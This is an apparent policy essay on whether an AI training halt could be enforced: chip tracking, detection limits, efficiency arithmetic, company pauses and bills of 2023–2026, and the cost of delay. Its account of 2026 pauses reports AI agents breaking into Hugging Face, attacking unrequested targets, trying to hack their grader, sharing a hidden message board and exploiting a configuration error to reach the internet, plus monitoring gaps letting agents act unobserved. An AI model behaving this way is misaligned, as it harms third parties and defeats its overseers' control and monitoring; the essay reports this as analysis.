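Any of these plans can fail in three ways. Someone could misuse monitored chips, divert new chips before they reach a monitored site, or use existing chips that inspectors never found. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement would break down first over hidden existing chips. Inspectors can always switch off a monitored data centre if they are unsure about it, and governments can halt chip production if they cannot track it, but neither measure stops someone from using chips in a building that inspectors don't know about.

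Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to their owners, but it looked only for very large data centres and located those holding just 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about ten times Fithian's minimum for training Astra, although the chips are unlikely to be all in one place.

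Satellite images reveal large data centres more reliably than small ones. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in these images, and it found every one in his sample that drew more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 10,000 H100 chips looks too large for the building that houses them. The equipment for 1,000 looks like what a hospital or hotel might have, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. Small clusters are also hard to identify from electricity records, because many ordinary businesses use as much power.

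Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection breaks down below about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests largely on Clymer's work. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues are slightly more optimistic. They think that finding 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, finding 1,000 is uncertain, and finding fewer than 100 is quite difficult.

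These limits apply to the size of a site, whereas most treaties would limit the size of a training run. The table relates the two, with times based on the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume for their 16 chips. At that efficiency, 100,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in four months, so the last column shows roughly how long it would take to repeat a run like Astra's.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Can outsiders find it if nobody hides it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
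|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Doubtful | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Hardly ever | 4 months | 320 years |

A ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP looks enforceable with present methods, at least against anyone who is not very good at hiding. MIRI's ceiling is much harder to enforce, because a cluster in a shipping container could exceed it in four months. Assessments of feasibility seem to differ partly because the two designs target different violations. The hardwired pause is meant to stop anyone from going well beyond Astra, while Scher and colleagues also worry about much smaller runs that use better methods.

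Inspectors could use paper trails as well as satellites. Fithian points out that AI chips leave long ones, since a business that buys $10 million of computers will want to deduct the cost from its taxes. Governments could also require owners to report clusters, question the technicians who build data centres and reward whistleblowers. These methods should work well against a company that hides chips from its own government, but less well when the government is hiding them, because it also keeps the tax records. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may well be the hardest part.

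### How long the limits would last

Algorithmic efficiency would weaken any limit on compute over time. Suppose that a treaty permits a tenth of the compute that dangerous training needs. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute needed falls to a third after one year and a ninth after two, and reaches a tenth after about 2.1 years. In general, if the margin is m and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the limit holds for

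ln(m) / ln(g) years.

A tenfold margin lasts 1.3 years if efficiency improves sixfold a year, and 8.8 years if it improves 1.3-fold a year.

Nobody knows which rate to use. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year, a historical average. Peter Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, a tenfold margin would be gone in about seven months.

The same formula applies to hidden sites. The next table assumes that dangerous training now takes 100,000 H100s for a few months, and that inspectors can find every site above a certain size. It gives the number of years until a site too small for them to find could run dangerous training.

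| Largest site that inspectors might miss | Margin | 1.3× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 H100s | 100 | 17.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 H100s | 1,000 | 26.3 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 16 H100s | 6,250 | 33.3 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 2.1 |

The rate of improvement matters more than the skill of the inspectors. At threefold a year, inspectors who could find sites a tenth as large would make a halt enforceable for 2.1 more years. Slowing the improvement to 1.3 times a year would add almost seven years, even if the inspectors got no better.

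Even if perfectly enforced, MIRI's 16-chip rule would last only eight years at the historical rate. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong in any case.

By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause with a tenfold margin requires efficiency to improve by less than about 26 percent a year. With a thousandfold margin, efficiency could double each year. A hardwired pause could therefore plausibly last a decade only if progress in training methods slows considerably or inspectors become much better at finding small sites.

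Progress would probably slow somewhat. Past improvements came while companies were spending more on experiments every year, and experiments also need chips. A pause that retired most training-capable chips would make many of those experiments impossible. This favours the hardwired design, but it is hard to say how large the effect would be.

The table leaves out some things that would shorten a halt. A site with a tenth of the chips can do the same training if it runs for ten times as long, so someone willing to wait could cheat with fewer chips than the table indicates. People might also train one model across many small sites. Peter Barnett reports that frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish better ways of training across sites, and he suggests countering this by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters.

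Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another idea like that could use up most of a tenfold margin without warning. A method quite different from present ones might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly matter.

Hardware would keep improving too, unless the agreement prevented it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, with AI at the level of the best human experts. Both comply but keep adding compute. A country that cheated late in the pause would have more compute than one that cheated early, so it would need less time to get back to the level at which both had stopped, and its rival would have less time to respond. The paper argues that an agreement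 holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance.

Both designs partly address this problem. The MIRI draft would let the council cap yearly chip production, and the hardwired pause would end production of chips that can be used for training. The hardwired pause seems better suited to a long halt, because the number of inference-only chips could grow without much helping anyone who broke the halt.

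### Restricting research

The arithmetic is why some plans restrict research as well as chips, although Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". Peter Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would likely require some restrictions on research.

An estimate of a few months is too pessimistic for a treaty with a comfortable margin. Even a tenfold margin, shrinking threefold a year, would last about two years, so a short pause could reasonably leave research unrestricted. A decade-long halt would almost certainly have to restrict research too.

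Checking that nobody is doing forbidden research is harder than counting chips, because research can happen on a laptop or a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They hope this is few enough for governments to interview them, protect whistleblowers and notice if several leading researchers vanished into a secret programme. The list of approved training methods would also help, because an unfamiliar method found by inspectors in a training run would be evidence of forbidden research.

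Peter Barnett sees several ways in which restrictions on research could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to track them. Governments that would not let foreigners into military data centres would probably not let them into classified research programmes either, and this would be a problem even if no such programme existed, because rivals would have no way to confirm it. (Keeping track of thousands of scientists also has a moral cost.)

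The line between forbidden and permitted research would also be hard to draw. Scher and colleagues want to allow narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but a better way to train a driving system might work for a general model too.

A more serious problem is that existing models already help with AI research. The MIRI draft permits inference on these models because Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI before it could automate that research. The more of the research these models can do, the less governments would achieve by tracking human researchers, and permitted inference would keep weakening the limits on training.

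Holliday is right that inference-only chips would prevent recursive self-improvement through the training of new models, but a model hardwired into such a chip could still search for better methods, and someone with a hidden cluster could use what it found. A treaty signed now would probably have to monitor some inference too, which would make it more intrusive than the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

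### What exists and what is only a design

Some methods of enforcing a halt are already in use. The United States restricts exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries, though smugglers get some chips through. Epoch AI's work shows that outsiders can find many of the largest data centres with public records and satellite images. The kind of inspection that the treaties would need is already routine in the nuclear field. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and hundreds of inspections took place in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The same methods may not work for AI, where forbidden activity is much harder to tell apart from permitted activity.

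The first inference-only chips also exist. *Hardwired*, an article on the startup Taalas, describes the company's HC1 chip, which has a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters built permanently into its circuits. Taalas claims the chip runs that model 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody has published an independent test. Frontier models are much larger. According to Peter Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte. Taalas says a single transistor can store four bits. At four bits per parameter, the HC1's model takes up about four gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights would need roughly 250 such chips working together.

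Taalas built the HC1 to save energy and money, and *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), a paper by Chinese researchers, proposes a similar design for the same reasons. This is encouraging for a hardwired pause, because companies might want the chips anyway. The main drawback for buyers is that a chip with a fixed model becomes outdated when a better model comes out, which would happen far less often under a pause. But nobody has shown that inference-only chips could replace the world's AI hardware, or that the more flexible kind would stop a government determined to train with them.

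Tools for checking what ordinary AI chips are doing are less advanced. They are meant to distinguish inference from training without revealing a company's secrets, for instance by using security features in the chip or rerunning a sample of the chip's work. Peter Barnett says these tools need to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and Fithian agrees that they are still in development. In 2024 Onni Aarne and two colleagues estimated that chip features able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still thought two to five years was the best guess.

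Pacing AI development would need many of the same tools as halting it. A government could enforce the compute shares that AI Futures Project proposes only if it knew what the chips were doing. According to Peter Barnett, the infrastructure for slowing or steering AI is largely the same as for halting it. Governments could therefore start building it before deciding whether to halt, slow or steer AI.

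Until the verification tools work, inspectors can use a crude but reliable check: confirming that a data centre has no power. If a treaty were signed tomorrow, they could therefore verify it at declared sites, but only by shutting down much of the inference (the running of already trained models) that makes a halt tolerable. Hidden sites would remain a problem with or without the tools.

### The closing window

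Several of these problems get worse with time. Peter Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classifies them by how easily each loss could be reversed. He considers some reversible, such as states refusing inspections or inspectors losing confidence in their monitoring tools. Others would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them. He thinks advances in training methods and the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse.

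A dangerous model is hard to get rid of because nobody knows how to prove that they have deleted it. A terabyte-sized model fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training normally leaves copies on many chips. Even a government that destroyed every copy could not prove this to its rivals, who would have to monitor every cluster able to run the model, including clusters that might have only a few chips.

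He also warns that there may be no clear sign that it is too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could start developing dangerous successors by itself. He therefore recommends acting early, starting with fairly modest steps: locating the chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, steering small customers towards renting chips in large data centres, funding better monitoring tools and requiring companies to report what their models can do.

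Barnett and Scher both want a halt, so they naturally urge governments to prepare for one quickly, but the main risk they describe doesn't depend on their views about extinction. Every year of threefold progress uses up almost half of a tenfold margin. A government that doesn't want to stop AI today but might want to in 2030 would lose much of its ability to do so if it waited until then to count the chips.

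## What happened when companies and governments tried, 2023 to 2026

People who have tried to slow or stop AI since 2023 have lacked the monitoring that an enforced halt would need. They have relied on appeals to companies, individual companies' decisions to stop, and politicians' proposals for bans. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training for a few weeks, but no rivals had agreed to stop together.

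### The six-month letter

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to The Indian Express, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. Some researchers in AI ethics opposed the letter because they thought it neglected present harms. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

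The signatories' failure is decent evidence that public appeals, even from famous people, are not enough to make competing companies stop. It doesn't show whether a government could enforce a halt, because the signatories had no means of making anyone comply.

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls present models a gold mine of insight and believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

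He may be right about alignment research, but a pause has other uses. Governments could have spent those six months starting to register chips and design inspections, neither of which requires studying a dangerous model, and there were far fewer chips to find then than now. They probably would not have done so, given how little of this work they did in the next three years.

### Promises that depended on rivals

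In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It did so when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its precautions to what its models can do. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Promising to stop alone requires little sacrifice while models are weak. The sacrifice becomes large at about the time when the company might have to keep its promise, and Anthropic dropped the pledge before then.

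In June Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a pause and said it would slow down if its rivals did too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

Nothing stopped in June, but a conditional promise to stop still has some value. If the race is a stag hunt, in which every company does best when they all stop, then publicly offering to stop if the others do is a sensible first move. The promise is empty only if nobody works on ways for the companies to check on each other.

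The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for that work. More than 1,000 people at frontier companies signed it, according to AI Futures Project. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026), but they did not ask their employers to stop training anything. The US government has not announced a programme to build the tools they wanted.

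### The pauses of August and September 2026

The first substantial pauses came after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* adds that OpenAI had spent months training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and noticed the board only after the attack.

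*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause in training its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, lasted just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express, and OpenAI then began releasing the model to a limited group of users. The company also held back its largest planned training run while it put new safeguards in place. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that run restarted on 28 August, although The Indian Express still described it as on hold in mid-September.

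Anthropic had incidents of its own. In August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding, so this pause affected only part of training.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company barred the models from the internet and had teams of AI agents try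 to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool used by many websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws in its own defences before it resumed training.

Late in September OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI continued with its other products. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that in early December the company agreed to offer its Astra models to more developers and businesses, and that its range by then included models numbered 6.2.

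These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the competition argument, which holds that no company can stop at all and stay competitive. OpenAI stopped twice in two months while Anthropic was competing with it closely, and it remained one of the leaders. However, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

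But the pauses were short, and OpenAI had a strong commercial reason for them. A company whose agents break into other businesses may face lawsuits and lose customers, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It is fairly normal for a company to stop and repair a product that is damaging other people's property, so the pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI would stop because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

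### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's delay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and the attack on Hugging Face was one of his two reasons for writing it (the other was AI's growing part in building its successors). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps:

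1. Independent evaluators work inside each frontier company, with about the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since let evaluators in. Zvi gives them credit for this but says the evaluators don't have the full access an employee would, because the companies have intellectual property to hide and the arrangement is expensive and annoying.

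The essay did not stop any training at first, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay came out. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from an enormous dataset. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay.

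Anthropic's November delay in training its latest model is the only company pause that did not directly follow an accident. It was still in force in early December. The company moved the training from November to January, and Amodei says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research at Anthropic has continued during the delay, which will make up for some of the lost time. But dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. If they stay in those roles, the move could matter more than the six-week delay.

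METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks did at the old pace, or about 1.8 times as much as in a full year before.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week stop uses up almost half of that lead, and a second uses up nearly all of it. A single company can remain a leader after stopping for weeks, but not for years.

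### Holding back a release and holding back research

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk supported Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. The record so far mostly supports his view. The longest delay that any of these companies has described was in releasing a model. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that it probably lost a good part of a several-month lead as a result.

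Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but it does little to slow the development of AI if the company keeps using the model for its own research. It might even make AI harder to govern, because outsiders would never have seen the most capable systems.

Anthropic's other announcement in November addresses this problem. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. (The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of everyone is a longer version of the same rule.)

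How much this slows a company depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which researchers can still use while they wait. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, they do as much in 14 days with the old model as they would in about 11.7 days (14 / 1.2) with the new one, so the rule delays them by 2.3 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by 10 to 15 days. If the new model would double their speed, the 14-day rule would delay them by seven days and the longer wait by 30 to 45.

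The voluntary version is close to symbolic for now. The rule would matter more as AI did more of the research, which is also when a slower pace would be most useful, so Amodei seems fair in calling it a first step towards a speed limit. But Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches points out that the exemption for such work leaves the company a lot of discretion.

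### Pauses with no condition for ending

If a company stops for six weeks and then trains the same model in the same way, it has postponed the danger by six weeks and done nothing else. People with very different aims make this objection. Amodei's question about 2023 was what anyone would have done with the time. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues from the opposite side that slowing down would do "nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", and that only a worldwide prohibition would. (Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for one.)

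Miotti overstates the point. Whether a delay reduces the danger depends on what people do during it, and some of the pauses in 2026 led to changes. When OpenAI resumed training in October, the models had no internet access and the company had closed off several ways they could escape. People can also begin a pause without a condition for ending it and set one later. The biologists who stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had not agreed on rules for resuming them, and they used the pause to write the rules.

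The objection is stronger against a pause that has neither a condition for ending it nor a plan to produce one. The March 2023 letter was open to this criticism, because the six-month pause it called for would presumably have ended on schedule whether or not anybody had learned anything. The pause in a bill before the US Congress is better in this respect, since it would last until there were federal safety regulations, though weak regulations would also end it.

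Someone also has to judge whether a pause's condition has been met, and the company pauses are weak on this point. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the patches. Anthropic's delay falls short of the company's own standard for a credible pause, because it ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress.

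In a more exact proposal, OpenAI's statement of 30 November suggested that the capability thresholds at which developers would have to prove their safeguards could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard for the model as choosing between ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI says this monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

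Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because anyone with access to the model can measure it on an agreed set of texts, and it falls fairly smoothly as models grow. But it is an imperfect guide to danger, because further training on practical tasks can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. This is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside it. Still, a threshold that outsiders can check is considerably better than relying on a company's own judgment.

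### The suspicion of self-interest

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later, and the shares had risen 15.9% by the end of the day. Sceptics find this convenient, because a company that calls its own product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that the companies asking for a slower pace were also raising enormous sums to build more capable systems.

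Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. Careful investors already knew about the delay, because the company had listed a delay of more than a month among the business risks in the document it filed for the offering in October.

That filing counts in Anthropic's favour. False statements to investors can have serious legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes the company moved something. The share price is also poor evidence of a publicity stunt, because a major stock index added the company on the same day, which forced some funds to buy.

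A more serious version of the suspicion is that rules could favor the leading companies. A rule that slows every company by the same amount keeps the leaders ahead, and Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would not require frontier developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage". Big companies can also afford auditors and evaluators more easily than small ones. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, because such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei's second step would therefore need exemptions from that law, and The Indian Express reports that the idea has caused antitrust worries inside the companies.

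Supporters can reply that a proposal may be good for the public even if it is good for Anthropic. A fire code that large hotels find easy to follow may still prevent fires. Supporters can also point to people who acted against their own financial interests. The employees who signed the July letter depend on these companies for their pay, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September to warn that superintelligence might kill everyone. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits, but Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

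The heads of these companies are probably worried to some extent, and probably also prefer, to some extent, remedies they find acceptable. Suspicion about their motives is a good reason to discount claims that only the company can check, such as when it would otherwise have started training. It is a much weaker reason to doubt METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving, or OpenAI's admissions about its own agents, which were embarrassing to make.

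One way to judge a warning from an AI company is to ask what the company is offering to give up. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, and urged the industry to depart from its "default path". Common Dreams reports that Fithian, the Berkeley statistician who helped to design the hardwired pause, noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or the government should intervene. By this test Anthropic and OpenAI have offered somewhat more, though neither has offered to stop for long.

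### Bans put before legislatures

The October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence was directed at governments instead of companies. People who agree on little else signed it, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed.

Two bills followed nearly a year later. On 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced what Miotti calls the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence. It would impose the ban in the United Kingdom and require the government to champion an international agreement. Within three days of Coxon's warning, more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties had urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill. These figures come from Miotti, who has good reason to present the bill's progress favourably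 because it is ControlAI's own. Later that month he was still calling on the government to adopt it.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also in September. The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, pause the development of other advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

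Neither bill seems to have become law by early December. In late November Sanders was still asking the incoming Democratic majority to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and his colleague Yassamin Ansari said that this could not wait until 2027. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress takes over in January, so the legislation will almost certainly have to wait until then and be reintroduced. It would then need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

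The ban in the British bill would do little by itself to prevent what its supporters fear, because most of the frontier companies are American. Its value would depend mainly on whether British diplomats could persuade the United States and China to join, and so far neither country has shown much interest.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has refused to slow AI down. "Whoever wins AI wins" was his response to Amodei's essay in September, according to Alberto. In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He has also said that it has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. (The initials stand for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

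His administration has been willing to accept measures that do not limit the pace of training. In September the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which is voluntary and unenforceable in court. That month the United States and China also agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it an "AI Dialogue", though the two accounts otherwise use almost the same words.

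*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries were due to talk again by November. Before Trump travelled to Shenzhen to meet Xi Jinping, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

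Agreeing on these topics would not require either country to do less AI training. The agreement on military decisions, if it holds, restricts how armies use AI, but a country could obey it while building superintelligence as fast as possible. So the dialogue is not a direct step toward a halt.

The incident channel could still help a little. One sceptical government is enough to prevent a mutual halt, and governments that told each other frankly about accidents like the one at Hugging Face might come to agree more about the danger. Or they might just learn what the other side's models can do and race harder.

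The founders of Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a report on the risks of advanced AI for the US State Department, say that arms-control negotiators are sceptical about an AI treaty. This is second-hand, but the negotiators' scepticism deserves some weight because they have done the closest work to negotiating one. Amodei similarly says that any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not be "militarily existential". The tools for checking what AI chips are doing may still be years from ready, so for now his conditions allow only limited agreements, which would not include a halt to frontier training.

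### The absence of a joint halt

As of December 2026, no two frontier AI companies have halted development together, and neither have any two governments. Opponents of a halt sometimes treat the last three and a half years as an experiment that has already failed, but this history is only weak evidence that a joint halt is impossible. We would expect the same history if a joint halt were possible but needed both the American and Chinese governments to want it, because the American government has said plainly that it does not.

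Supporters and skeptics of a halt would predict different outcomes if an American president wanted one and proposed it to China, with inspections. No president has done so. If such a proposal failed, the supporters' case would be weaker, and weaker still if it failed because the inspectors could not do their work.

Pauses that companies make alone are easier to learn from, because there have now been several. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they can pause for weeks. Every pause so far has been shorter than a frontier company's typical lead, so none has forced a company to choose between its safety standards and its place in the race. Anthropic may face that choice in January. If it is still dissatisfied with its security by then, and its rivals have kept training, each further month of waiting will set it back much more than the first six weeks did.

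## Weighing the lives lost to delay against the risk avoided

If the United States and China agreed to a halt and inspectors could enforce it, people would still die of cancer, heart disease and old age while it lasted, and a superintelligence might have saved them. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Barnett and colleagues, who also hope for medical cures, are milder, and argue that keeping human labour relevant for a little longer is a poor reason to wait.

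Delaying an AI that could save lives is not murder if the AI might have killed the same people. A regulator who holds back an untested drug also lets patients die, and whether that is right depends on how likely the drug is to poison them. So it matters how many people would die because of a delay and how much danger the delay would remove.

### A break-even calculation

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.7%. Suppose, for simplicity, that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or end nearly all deaths at once. Call the chance of extinction p₀ if someone launches it now and p₁ if they launch it a year from now, and call the share of people who die in a year d. Launching now saves an average share of 1 − p₀ of the people alive today. Waiting a year saves (1 − d)(1 − p₁) of them, which is better if

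p₀ − p₁ > d(1 − p₁).

In words, a year's delay has to cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, times the chance of surviving the later launch. (The last factor is there because people who die during the wait lose only a chance of rescue.)

| Chance of extinction if launched now | Cut that justifies a year's delay, in percentage points | The same cut as a share of the danger |
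|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 70% |
| 5% | 0.67 | 13% |
| 10% | 0.63 | 6% |
| 20% | 0.56 | 3% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.7% |

Whether a year's delay would save lives on balance depends mostly on how dangerous superintelligence is to begin with. If the danger is 1%, safety researchers would have to remove most of it within that year, which would be hard. If it is 20%, they would have to remove only about a thirtieth. At 5% to 10%, where many of the forecasts mentioned earlier lie, they would have to remove between 6% and 13% of the danger. That seems achievable in a year of serious work on capable models, but nobody knows how to measure such a reduction. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, and if he is right, a delay of that length would probably save lives.

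Even if the cures came 20 years after superintelligence, a year's delay would move them from year 20 to year 21 and still lead to about a year's worth of additional deaths. The number would be lower if delaying superintelligence by a year delayed the cures by less than a year, for example because hospitals and regulators used the time to speed up clinical trials. It would also be lower if superintelligence prevented fewer deaths. If half of all deaths continued anyway, perhaps because poor countries could not get the treatments, the break-even reduction in risk would be roughly 0.35 points instead of 0.7.

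### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts years of life instead of deaths. He objects to comparing building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He prefers to compare the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation.

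His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

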